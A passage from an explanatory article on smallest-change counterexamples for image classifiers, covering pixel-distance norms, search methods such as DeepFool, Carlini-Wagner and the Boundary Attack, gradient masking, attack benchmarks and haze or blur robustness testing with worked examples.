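# Smallest-change counterexamples as a test of image classifier robustness

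## What a smallest-change counterexample is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "50 km/h sign". A smallest-change counterexample is a copy of a correctly labeled picture with the smallest change of a given kind that makes the classifier mislabel it. The change might be haze, blur, a rotation, or small adjustments to individual pixels. Engineers use these images to judge how much of each kind of change a classifier withstands. A traffic-sign classifier that first errs in haze so thick that a driver could barely see the sign is more robust to haze than one that errs in light mist.

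In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues posed the problem for neural networks, the layered functions fitted to data that most modern image classifiers rely on. They searched for the closest image to a given one that the network would label differently. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found one that people could hardly tell from the original. They called these images adversarial examples, and later papers call a search for them an attack. These security terms fit badly when the change is haze, which involves no attacker. The terms "counterexample" and "search" apply whether or not there is an attacker.

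### The classifier and its decision boundary

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A grey-scale image has one number per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour image has three, so a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a function that turns this list into scores, one for each class. It labels the image with the class that has the highest score. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this label as C(x) = arg maxᵢ F(x)ᵢ, where F(x)ᵢ is the score of class i for image x.

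Changing the pixels changes the scores. The decision boundary is the set of images where two classes tie for the top score, so a tiny change to the pixels can change the label.

Suppose a classifier sorts two-pixel images into "light" and "dark". With two classes, only the difference between their scores matters, so the classifier can compute a single number, f(x) = w·x + b, and label the image "light" if the result is positive and "dark" if it is negative. If w = (3, 4) and b = −2, then f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, and the decision boundary is the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 2. The image (1, 1), in which both pixels are white, scores 3 + 4 − 2 = 5, so the classifier correctly labels it "light".

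### Distance in pixels

How far is the image (1, 1) from that line? The answer depends on how one measures the difference between two images. The usual measures are norms, rules that turn a list of pixel differences into a single size:

- ℓ0 counts the pixels that differ (strictly it is not a norm, though papers call it one).
- ℓ1 adds up the absolute differences.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
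- ℓ∞ is the largest single difference.

For ℓ2, the shortest path to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the change as r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂². Here ‖w‖₂ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so r = −(5/25)(3, 4) = (−0.6, −0.8), a change of length 5/5 = 1. Adding r to the original image gives (0.4, 0.2), whose score is exactly 0. That score is a tie, so the counterexample lies slightly beyond this image. The paper's search method, also called DeepFool, uses this formula and makes the final change 2 percent longer to get past the tie.

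*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) shows that the ℓ∞ distance to a linear boundary is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 5/7, or about 0.71, and darkening both pixels by that amount reaches the boundary. For ℓ1 the divisor is the largest absolute weight, which gives 5/4 = 1.25, with the whole change falling on the second pixel. But a pixel at 1 can drop by at most 1. With the second pixel fully black the image still scores 1, so the first pixel must drop by 1/3, and the smallest ℓ1 change that gives a valid image is about 1.33. Szegedy and colleagues include this restriction in their statement of the problem by requiring every altered pixel to stay between 0 and 1. The smallest ℓ0 change is 2 pixels, because blacking out either pixel alone leaves the score positive.

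For any given change, the ℓ∞ size is at most the ℓ2 size, which is at most the ℓ1 size. The sizes 0.71 and 1 are therefore on different scales, and the smaller number does not mean that the classifier is weaker in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2.

### Distance along a transformation

Haze calls for another kind of measurement. A transformation T(x, ε) is a rule that changes image x by an adjustable amount, the level ε. The smallest level, ε*(x), is the lowest ε at which the classifier labels T(x, ε) wrongly. For haze, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, mix every pixel with a fixed haze colour c:

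T(x, ε) = (1 − ε)x + εc

At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 only the solid colour remains.

Suppose the haze is a dark colour, (0.2, 0.1), which scores 0.6 + 0.4 − 2 = −1 on its own. As the haze level ε rises from 0 to 1, the score of the hazed image falls linearly from 5 to −1, so it equals 5 − 6ε. The smallest level at which the score reaches zero is therefore ε = 5/6, or about 0.83, and the image there is roughly (0.33, 0.25).

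The limit for this image and classifier is therefore 1, 0.71 or 0.83, depending on how the change is measured. The first two are pixel distances and the third is a proportion of haze, and no conversion between them holds in general. A different haze colour would change only the third. Under mid-grey haze, (0.5, 0.5), the score is 5 − 3.5ε, which is still 1.5 when the haze is total (ε = 1). No level of that haze produces a counterexample, although the nearest misclassified image is as close as before.

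The difference comes from how many images each measure includes. With haze of a fixed colour, only the images along a single path through the space of possible images count. A limit in pixel distance includes every image within that distance. The same notation works for pixel distance if T(x, ε) stands for the set of all images within distance ε of x. Then ε*(x) is the smallest distance at which the classifier gets any image in the set wrong.

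The two-pixel classifier is a simplified example because its boundary is straight. Göpfert and colleagues prove that, ignoring the limits on pixel values, distances to a straight boundary in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ are fixed multiples of one another, so the image nearest the boundary in one norm is nearest in all three. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. Göpfert and colleagues construct a set of points that all lie at ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola but at various distances in the other two norms.

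### What a search shows and what a proof shows

A formula gives the exact size of the smallest change for the two-pixel classifier, but there is usually no such formula for a neural network. Szegedy and colleagues noted that exact computation is hard in general. In practice, people find an upper or lower bound instead.

A search tries altered images until the classifier gets one wrong, which gives an upper bound on ε*. If it finds a counterexample at level 0.9, then ε* is at most 0.9, and it may be smaller because the search could have missed a closer counterexample. In the two-pixel example, the closest counterexample that can be found by darkening both pixels equally is at ℓ2 distance 1.01, slightly more than the true minimum of 1. Someone who alters one pixel at a time will find no counterexample and might conclude that no change can fool the classifier.

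Researchers have made that mistake on real networks. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks more robust, cut the success rate of existing searches from 95 percent to 0.5 percent. Carlini and Wagner then wrote stronger searches and found counterexamples on distilled networks for every image they tried.

A proof gives a lower bound on ε* by showing that no counterexample exists up to some level. One way to get such a proof is to bound how fast the score can fall, as *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) does. In the two-pixel example, the score starts at 5 and drops by at most 5 for each unit of ℓ2 distance, so no change shorter than 1 can bring it to zero. If we could show only that the score drops by at most 10 per unit, the same argument would give a lower bound of 0.5, which is correct but loose.

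The steepest slope of a network is hard to find. Weng and colleagues estimate it from the slopes at randomly sampled points. The resulting score, CLEVER, estimates a lower bound on the size of the smallest change but doesn't guarantee one. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) gives cases where the score is too high. Overestimates are the dangerous kind of error because a security guarantee needs a size below which no change can make the classifier fail.

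Turning up the haze in small steps and stopping at the first error works for the two-pixel classifier, because its score falls steadily. It is not reliable for a network, which can be wrong at a low level of haze, right at a higher one and then wrong again. Paterson and colleagues found an image on which this happens. Correct labels at the tested levels therefore don't rule out errors between them. Ruling those out requires a verifier, a program that either proves that no counterexample exists within a stated range or returns one.

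When the two bounds meet, the smallest level is known. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, found it for some images on a very small digit-recognition network. A good search had overshot the true ℓ∞ minimum for those images by about 12 percent on average. This is reassuring about the search, but it is weak evidence about networks thousands of times larger. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also point out that such proofs generally cover a specific set of images and guarantee nothing about any other image, including the ones a deployed system will see.

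### From single images to a robustness curve

One image says little about a classifier, so evaluators compute ε* for a whole test set and plot the results. The robustness curve gives, for each level ε, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when it has to withstand every change up to that level:

ρ(ε) = (number of test images with ε*(x) > ε) / (number of test images)

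An image that the classifier gets wrong before any change counts as having ε* = 0. In a hypothetical test of five images under haze, the classifier mislabels one from the start, fails on three others at levels 0.30, 0.55 and 0.83, and never fails on the last. The curve starts at 80 percent, drops to 60 at 0.30, to 40 at 0.55 and to 20 at 0.83, and stays there. Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the term, plot the share of images the classifier gets wrong, so their curves rise where these fall. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use the falling version in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

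Each search result is at or above the true ε*, so a curve plotted from search results is at or above the true curve and makes the classifier look at least as robust as it is.

Plotting a curve is useful because results at a single level can mislead. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared training methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, a network trained on counterexamples still labelled 62 percent of the images correctly, and a network trained with a different robust method labelled 57 percent correctly. At 4/255, the first network fell to 32 percent and the second to 43 percent, so the choice of level determines which one appears more robust. Of 22 recent conference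 papers that Risse and colleagues checked, 12 gave results for only one level.

### Who uses this evidence

Developers use robustness curves to choose between models, as Paterson and colleagues intend, because the most accurate classifier in clear air may not be the best one in fog. Safety engineers need requirements they can check before a system goes into use. Assessors, who test and certify systems that other people built, need evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's word. Security researchers want to know what an attacker could do.

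Worst cases are also worth looking for when nobody is attacking. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. A deliberate search for failures might tell the two apart.

Researchers disagree on what to measure, even for the two-pixel image. Szegedy and colleagues, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner measure the distance in pixels to the nearest misclassified image, and would report 1 or 0.71. Paterson and colleagues think it is more informative to measure the level of a change that a camera will actually encounter, and would report 0.83 for haze. People who work on verifiers treat either number as provisional until a proof rules out anything smaller. Hu, Salay and colleagues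 (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, use human vision as the standard. They would ask whether people can still tell light from dark at a haze level of 0.83; if not, the failure does not count against the classifier. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, doubt that the search should be for the nearest failure. They would ask how likely the label is to change under the disturbances expected in use, which for this image means how often the haze will be thicker than 0.83.

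## The nearest misclassified image, measured in pixels

The main argument for looking for the nearest misclassified image is that an engineer doesn't have to decide beforehand which kinds of change matter, such as haze. Any image within a given pixel distance of the original counts, whether the difference comes from a scratched lens, a compression fault, an attacker's edit, or something nobody has thought of. If the classifier labels all of those images correctly, only a change larger than that distance can make it fail. To compare classifiers, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide the distance to the nearest misclassified image by the norm of the original and average over the test set.

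Random changes are a poor substitute for a deliberate search. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. Changes found by search, averaging 0.065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, made the network mislabel every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on only 4.3 percent of the images. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that counterexamples lie in "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely hits.

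Pixel distance also makes classifiers easy to compare, because two laboratories need only use the same norm and test images, and don't have to agree on a haze colour or blur pattern. Its supporters claim little more for it. Carlini and Wagner say that no norm matches human judgements of similarity perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one. Carlini and colleagues call limits on pixel distance highly restrictive and a poor match for real threats, but defend them as well defined and add that a classifier that fails this test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That inference is more convincing for attackers than for weather, because attackers can choose exactly the change they need.

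The size of a change, given as a single number, also doesn't determine what the change looks like. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, capped how far any one colour value could move without altering the limit on the total ℓ1 change. Across 18 combinations of search method, network and dataset, the searches kept a median of 97 percent of their successes, while the largest change to any one colour value fell by a median of 80 percent. The same ℓ1 limit therefore allows both conspicuous changes to a few pixels and faint changes across the whole image.

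### From a penalty to a straight line

Most search methods use the gradient, which lists how fast a score changes as each pixel changes. One forward pass through a neural network produces the scores, and one backward pass produces the gradient. Researchers count each pass as a query and usually measure the computation a search needs by its number of queries.

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the closest image that the network would give some chosen wrong label l. A yes-or-no condition such as "the label is l" has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a penalty and minimised

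c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

over all changes r that keep the pixels between 0 and 1. The loss is large when the network gives label l a low probability. The weight c sets the exchange rate between the two terms. If c is too large, staying close to the original matters most and the label never changes. If c is too small, the label changes but the image moves further than it needs to. The method therefore solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c and looks for the one that gives the closest counterexample. This would be exact if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest level. The loss of a neural network has many dips, and the search can settle in the wrong one.

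The earlier method was also slow, taking more than 50 seconds per image when Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed it on a CIFAR-10 network in 2015. Their own method, DeepFool, took about one second. DeepFool treats the classifier's decision boundary as straight, takes the smallest step that would reach it if it were, and repeats from the new point.

One step is easy to compute by hand. Take a two-pixel classifier with a curved boundary, which labels an image "light" if f(x) = x₁x₂ − 0.1 is positive. The white image (1, 1) scores 0.9. The gradient of f is (x₂, x₁), which is (1, 1) at this image, so the formula for a straight boundary gives

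r = −f(x)w / ‖w‖₂² = −(0.9/2)(1, 1) = (−0.45, −0.45)

The new image, (0.55, 0.55), still scores about 0.20. Recomputing the gradient at each new image gives (0.37, 0.37) and then (0.32, 0.32). The steps converge to the boundary at (0.316, 0.316), an ℓ2 distance of 0.967 from the starting image.

The boundary also passes through (0.11, 0.89), which is only 0.894 away and so closer than the point DeepFool finds, because darkening one pixel almost completely is a smaller change than darkening both by two thirds. DeepFool misses this closer point because each step moves straight toward the boundary, and the method stops once it crosses, without searching along the boundary for anything nearer. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the procedure is greedy and may not reach the smallest change. With more than two classes, each step first estimates the distance to every rival class and then moves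 toward the closest.

DeepFool found much smaller changes than the quickest method of the time, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step. On GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19 percent of the image's norm, compared with 4.7 percent for the fast gradient sign method. The larger changes also distorted comparisons between classifiers. The fast gradient sign method made one digit classifier look 2.6 times as robust as another, while the ratio was 1.8 with DeepFool.

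### Carlini and Wagner's search over the weight

In 2016 Carlini and Wagner went back to the penalty and tested which version of it worked best. They put the weight on the other term and minimised

‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ)

where δ is the change and g is the amount by which the best competing score exceeds the score of the chosen wrong label, or zero if the wrong label is already ahead. The term disappears once the image has the wrong label, and only the distance is left to reduce.

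The straight-boundary classifier from the previous section, f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, shows the effect of the weight c. The starting image is (1, 1), and the distance is squared ℓ2. With c = 0.2, the best trade-off is the image (0.7, 0.6), which scores 2.5 and is still classified as "light". With c = 0.4, it is (0.4, 0.2), which is exactly on the boundary, at the minimum distance of 1. Any c below 0.4 leaves the image on the "light" side.

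Nobody knows the right weight c for a neural network in advance, so Carlini and Wagner find it by binary search. They raise c after a failure and lower it after a success, halving the interval each time. On a digit classifier, weights below 0.1 rarely produced a counterexample, while weights above 1 always did. The changes at these higher weights were larger than necessary, because the search then changes the label first and reduces the distance only afterwards. The smallest weight that worked gave a distance within 5 percent of the best weight's result in 70 percent of cases, and within 30 percent in 98 percent of cases.

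Carlini and Wagner also changed how the search keeps pixel values between 0 and 1. If the search only clips values outside this range, a pixel's unclipped value can end up so far outside it that small changes don't affect the clipped image. The gradient for that pixel is then zero, so the search can't bring it back. They instead write each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every w, and search over w.

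### Shrinking and widening the radius

Solving the whole problem again for each weight takes many queries. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor et al., 2021) drops the weight and adjusts the allowed distance during a single run. The method keeps a current image and a radius ε around the original, and repeats two steps.

1. Adjust the radius. If the current image is misclassified, record it if it is the closest so far, and shrink ε by a small fraction γ. If it is correctly labelled but the search has already found a counterexample, widen ε by the fraction γ. If the search has found none yet, use the gradient to estimate how far away the boundary is and set ε to reach it.
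2. Move the image a short way in the direction that lowers the correct label's lead, then pull it back inside the radius and into the valid pixel range.

The fraction γ falls during the run, so the radius changes by smaller and smaller amounts. On the curved two-pixel classifier, the first estimate of the radius is 0.9/√2, or 0.64, the same as DeepFool's first step. Suppose the search has reached DeepFool's answer at 0.967 and γ is 5 percent. The radius drops to 0.92. Darkening both pixels equally no longer causes a misclassification at that distance, but other images inside the radius are misclassified, and if the current image is even slightly off the diagonal, the gradient step moves it towards one of them. Another cut takes the radius to 0.87, where no image is misclassified, so the radius widens again and settles near the true minimum of 0.894.

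An image that starts exactly on the diagonal stays there because the gradient is the same for both pixels, so evaluators repeat such searches from random starting points. Even then, the method finds only a local optimum, a counterexample with no other counterexample in its immediate neighbourhood that is closer to the original image.

Pintor and colleagues also argue for minimum-distance searches in general. A search with a fixed limit tests only whether an image can be misclassified within that limit, so each new limit requires another run. A minimum-distance search returns one distance per image, and those distances give the robustness curve at every limit.

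### Searching with only the label

The owner of a commercial classifier may show outsiders only its labels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes a search that needs nothing more, called the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that is already misclassified, usually pure random noise, and works back towards the original. At each step it tries a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original unchanged, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the new image only if it is still misclassified. The attack also adjusts its step sizes as it runs. When the boundary is nearly straight at the scale of the steps, about half of the sideways moves should stay misclassified, so a much lower share means the steps are too long.

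The method did nearly as well as methods with full access to the model. On ResNet-50, another photograph classifier, its median squared change per pixel was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ for DeepFool and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ for Carlini and Wagner's search at its default settings. But it needed a great many queries, partly because it did not use information from discarded moves.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) starts from a point on the boundary and tries many tiny random moves. It multiplies each move by +1 if the result is misclassified and by −1 if it is not, then averages them. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the misclassified side, which gives the approximate direction of the gradient from labels alone. The method takes a step in that direction, then finds the boundary again by binary search along the line back to the original image.

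### When a search fails for technical reasons

Label-only searches are useful even to people with full access to a network, because gradients can be uninformative. Suppose a developer multiplies all of a classifier's scores by 100. No label changes, so the counterexamples stay the same. But networks usually turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. With two classes, a lead of 5 points gives the runner-up a probability of about 0.7 percent, while a lead of 500 gives it e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which standard arithmetic on graphics processors rounds to zero. The computed probabilities are then flat around the image, so a search that follows their gradient has no direction to move in. It finds no counterexample, and the image wrongly appears to resist every change.

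Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a training method that seemed to defeat nearly all searches until Carlini and Wagner used the classifier's scores instead of its probabilities. Carlini and colleagues call the general problem gradient masking, and stress that it hides counterexamples without removing any. Brendel and colleagues list other causes, such as components that have no gradient or that behave randomly. Their label-only search also found counterexamples on distilled networks. In every such case the robustness curve is too high, and an engineer can't tell from the curve alone whether the classifier was strong or the search was broken.

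Some search failures are easy to detect. With no limit on the size of the change, a working search should always succeed, since it could turn the picture into something else entirely. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) ran this check in *AttackBench* on 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based searches. One of them succeeded on only 38 to 43 percent of CIFAR-10 images, depending on the norm.

A success rate that rises when the rules get stricter is another sign that a search is missing counterexamples. In a 2026 test by Shirian and colleagues, a leading modern ℓ1 search fooled a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, on 63.5 percent of images. When they also forbade any colour value to move by more than 4/255, the search succeeded on 67.25 percent. The looser rule allowed every altered image that the stricter one did, so the original search had missed counterexamples for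 at least 3.75 percent of the images. The classifier was an ordinary network that nobody had designed to mask its gradients.

### Scoring one search against many

How close does a search come to the true minimum? For large networks the minimum is unknown, so Cinà and colleagues compare each search with the best result that any of the searches found. For every image they take the smallest distance across the whole collection. Scionis and colleagues, several of them also from Cagliari, call the robustness curve built from these distances the attack frontier. They call the score of a search relative to it the Attack Optimality Index:

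AOI = (ρ(0)·ε_min − A) / (ρ(0)·ε_min − A*)

Here ρ(0) is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly before any change, and ε_min is the distance at which the frontier reaches zero. A is the area under the search's curve up to ε_min, and A* is the area under the frontier. A search that finds nothing has an area of ρ(0)·ε_min under its curve and scores 0. A search that matches the frontier on every image scores 1.

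Suppose a test has two images, both labelled correctly at first, and the smallest distances that any search found are 0.5 and 1.0. Then ε_min is 1, and the area under the frontier is the average distance, 0.75. A search that finds 0.6 and 1.0 has an area of 0.8, so its index is (1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.8. Now suppose somebody adds a search that finds a counterexample for the first image at 0.4. The frontier's area drops to 0.7 and the old search's index drops to 0.67, although its own results haven't changed. The index therefore measures how close a search comes to the best known distances. If every search in the collection misses the same closer counterexample, they can all still score close to 1, so a high index doesn't prove that a search found the smallest possible changes.

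With a limit of 2,000 queries per image, no search in AttackBench reached a perfect average. The best averages on CIFAR-10 were 98.4 percent for ℓ0, 93.2 for ℓ1, 92.9 for ℓ2 and 97.6 for ℓ∞. More worrying for engineers, two evaluators could report using the same search on the same classifier and disagree badly about its robustness because their software differs. Auto-projected gradient descent (APGD), a widely used search, looks for a counterexample within a fixed radius and adjusts its own step size. Its original code scored 90.9 percent for ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, while the version in a popular library scored 26 percent. The library defaulted to five random restarts instead of one, which used up the queries before the search could try smaller radii. On ImageNet, in ℓ2, the original code scored 36.2 percent and a different library's version scored 95.9. Cinà and colleagues connect this gap with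 the two versions' different loss functions.

### Choosing an ensemble by greedy allocation

To compensate for the weakness of single searches, researchers usually run several and keep the best result. AutoAttack, the standard package for this, runs four in sequence: two versions of APGD with different loss functions, a search that moves along the boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, ranks its entries by the share of images they still classify correctly under AutoAttack at one fixed distance. AutoAttack does not report the smallest distance for each image or indicate how many counterexamples it missed.

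Scionis and colleagues set out in July 2026 to replace it with ensembles of minimum-distance searches. Their pool contains seven searches, including Pintor and colleagues' method and a new version of APGD that shrinks and widens its radius in the same way. Only two of the seven support every norm, so the mix varies from ℓ0 to ℓ∞. Each search can run in its plain form or target, in turn, the nine wrong labels that the classifier rates most likely, and five can also restart from random points. A single run may use up to 1,000 queries. Running every search to its limit produces the frontier, but few evaluators would use that much computation on each new classifier.

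To get most of the benefit with fewer queries, they record how each search's distances improve as its queries increase, then build an ensemble greedily, starting with no searches. At each stage, the algorithm calculates how much raising any one search's allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries would increase the average index over a set of training models. It makes the change with the largest gain per extra query, and continues until the budget runs out or no increase would raise the average. If 100 more queries on one search would add 0.5 points and 400 more on another would add 1.2, the algorithm picks the first, because it gains 0.5 points per 100 queries and the second gains only 0.3.

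The allocations are very uneven. With 12,000 queries per image, the ℓ∞ ensemble uses 7,500 on versions of APGD, 3,500 on a search called PDPGD and 1,000 on Pintor and colleagues' method. An equal split would waste queries on searches that mostly rediscover what the others have found.

The test used 30 classifiers, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. The algorithm chose its allocations using 17 of them, and the other 13 were held out for testing. With 12,000 queries, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack's optimality index on all 13 held-out classifiers for ℓ1, on 12 for ℓ2 and on 10 for ℓ∞. Their average index on these classifiers was 98.9 percent for ℓ1 and 99.6 percent for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The averages on the training and held-out classifiers differed by at most 0.4 points, so the allocations carry over to classifiers not used to choose them. Increasing the queries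 from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average most for ℓ1, by 1.1 points, and least for ℓ∞, by 0.3. For ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the held-out scores ranged from 98.1 to 99.8 percent.

The comparison favours the new ensembles in some ways. Their members come from the same pool that defines the frontier, but that pool lacks two of AutoAttack's four parts. A counterexample that only AutoAttack found would not move the frontier. AutoAttack also gives only one point on the curve per run, so Scionis and colleagues had to run it at ten distances and join the points with straight lines.

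Counting the images still labelled correctly at AutoAttack's own reference distance is a fairer test, because it involves no frontier. By this count, the ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 held-out classifiers in ℓ2 and on 10 in ℓ1, but on only 5 in ℓ∞, the norm most evaluators use. On one ImageNet classifier in ℓ2, AutoAttack left 203 of 1,000 images correctly labelled and the 12,000-query ensemble left 155, so AutoAttack alone would have overstated the classifier's robust accuracy by almost five percentage points. In ℓ∞ the largest gap favoured AutoAttack, which left 322 images correctly labelled while the ensemble left 331. An evaluator with enough compute should run both and keep the smaller distance for each image.

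Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries. If a new classifier's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established classifier's curve after 12,000, they say the evaluator can reject the new one immediately, because further searching can only lower its curve. This rule is sound for comparing results from this ensemble, but it doesn't prove which classifier is more robust, because both curves are only upper bounds and a better search might lower the established classifier's curve by more.

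The pool's creators acknowledge a more serious gap. All seven searches use gradients, so a classifier that masks its gradients could make them all fail and raise the whole frontier. They propose adding label-only searches. Until those are added, a high curve from these ensembles needs a separate check with an attack such as the Boundary Attack.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Robust accuracy is the height of the robustness curve at one chosen distance. The two best CIFAR-10 classifiers that Scionis and colleagues tested have a robust accuracy of about 68 percent at the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, roughly 3 percent of the range from black to white. In 2021 Pintor and colleagues listed 59.5 percent for a classifier then among RobustBench's top five, and 44 percent for a well-known earlier one. Progress has been steady but slow. Even the best classifiers still misclassify close to a third of the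 images after a change that is hard to see. On ImageNet the best result is about 54 percent at 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit. With 1,000 images, each of these figures has a sampling margin of about three points either way, and a better search could lower any of them.

All 30 are conventional image classifiers. Developers now also label images with vision-language models, which take text as well as images, but these figures don't measure how those models would perform.

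Even a perfect search may find that the nearest misclassified image is one no instrument could record. Flek, Janik and colleagues (2025), in *MiniFool*, encountered this problem with networks that sort images from a neutrino detector at the South Pole. The smallest change that flips a label in these images can require a negative amount of light or break a conservation law. Their search keeps the trade-off between distance and label that Szegedy and colleagues introduced, but divides each pixel's change by that pixel's measurement uncertainty. A change then counts as small if ordinary measurement error could have produced it, however many pixels it touches.

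## Haze, blur and rotation: changes that a camera will meet

Paterson and colleagues pick a change that the camera will meet in use, such as haze, and measure how much of it the classifier withstands before it mislabels the image. This measure replaces pixel distance, which the neutrino search still uses but corrects for the instrument.

They argue that pixel distance is a poor measure of weather effects, because weather rarely changes an image by only a small pixel distance. White haze at level 0.1 is a light mist, but it changes a black pixel by 0.1, about three times the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. If an image contains any black, a proof that a classifier labels everything within that limit correctly covers white haze only up to a level of about 0.03.

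They also want a result that an engineer can picture. Someone choosing a camera can compare a hazed traffic sign with photographs of real fog, but would learn little from a smallest ℓ∞ distance of 0.006. The drawback is that somebody must choose the transformations in advance, which isn't necessary when the test limits pixel distance instead.

### The formulas for haze, contrast and blur

DeepCert, their tool, comes with three transformations. The haze formula, given earlier, mixes every pixel with a fixed haze colour in the proportion ε. The contrast formula imitates a camera whose range of brightness is too narrow for the scene:

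x′ = max(0, min(1, (x − 0.5ε) / (1 − ε)))

At ε = 0.5, a light pixel with value 0.8 becomes (0.8 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.1, which the formula caps at 1. A dark pixel with value 0.3 drops to 0.1, and mid-grey stays at 0.5. As ε approaches 1, almost every pixel turns fully black or fully white.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours:

x′ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₗ αₖₗ xᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₗ

The weights α add up to 1 and follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, so nearer pixels have more weight. For example, weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ change a sharp edge in a single row of pixels from 0, 0, 1, 1 to 0, 0.25, 0.75, 1. The level ε is proportional to the standard deviation of the curve, so a higher level spreads each pixel over a wider area.

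All three levels run from 0 to 1, but they are not on a common scale. Haze at level 1 erases the picture, whereas blur at level 1 is the widest the tool's settings allow and may leave the picture recognisable. So a classifier that withstands haze up to 0.7 and blur up to 0.5 is not necessarily weaker against blur.

### Halving the bracket

For each image and each transformation, DeepCert searches for the level at which the label goes wrong.

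1. Run the classifier on the unchanged image. If the label is already wrong, record a level of 0 and stop.
2. Otherwise, start with a bracket from 0 to 1 and test the image at the midpoint.
3. If the label there is right, the midpoint becomes the lower end of the bracket. If it is wrong, the midpoint becomes the upper end.
4. Repeat until the bracket is narrower than 0.002.

Nine halvings are enough, because 1/2⁹ is about 0.00195. Each image therefore takes ten runs of the classifier, whereas a thorough pixel search takes thousands.

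Under dark haze, the two-pixel classifier's score is 5 − 6ε, which reaches zero at ε = 5/6. In the search, the label is right at 0.5 and 0.75, wrong at 0.875 and right at 0.8125. After nine halvings the bracket runs from 0.832 to 0.834. DeepCert then generates the counterexample at the upper end, where the search has already shown that the classifier fails. Mid-grey haze never changes this classifier's label, so the label is right at every midpoint, the bracket closes on 1 and there is no counterexample.

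Repeatedly halving the range of haze levels can overstate the smallest level that causes an error. A network may misclassify an image in light haze, classify it correctly in slightly thicker haze, and then misclassify it again as the haze thickens further, as one network did on a CIFAR-10 image. The search can then find the later error and miss the earlier one.

### Software for finding the smallest level

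Paterson and colleagues released their code as a Python package called Contextual Robustness. The user supplies a trained network, labelled images and a function that applies the transformation. The package returns the smallest level it found for each image, the counterexamples, and curves for each class and each network.

Captum, an open-source library for examining neural networks, has a more general tool called MinParamPerturbation. It takes any function with an adjustable parameter and looks for the smallest value that changes the label. In the library's tutorial, the function is a Gaussian blur, and the parameter is the width in pixels of the square it averages over. The tool tries widths of 1, 3, 5 and so on, up to a limit of 31. At a width of 7, a small CIFAR-10 network relabels a truck as a car.

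This linear mode stops at the first failure among the values it tries, so a correct result at a later value doesn't affect the outcome. It can still miss an error between two tested values. Like DeepCert, a binary mode halves the range, which takes fewer runs but can also miss errors.

The example also shows that a parameter can easily fail to measure what its user intends. The tutorial sets the width of the square but not the standard deviation of the blur, so the underlying image library draws the standard deviation at random between 0.1 and 2 on every attempt. The tool makes five attempts at each width, and another run could return a different answer. An engineer can get a repeatable limit by fixing the width and searching over the standard deviation.

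The parameter can also be unrelated to weather, such as the number of pixels blacked out. In the same tutorial, the tool blacks out pixels 16 at a time, in an order based on their importance to the label. The classifier's label changes from "truck" to "frog" once the tool has blacked out 304 of the 1,024 pixels.

### Speed-limit signs in haze

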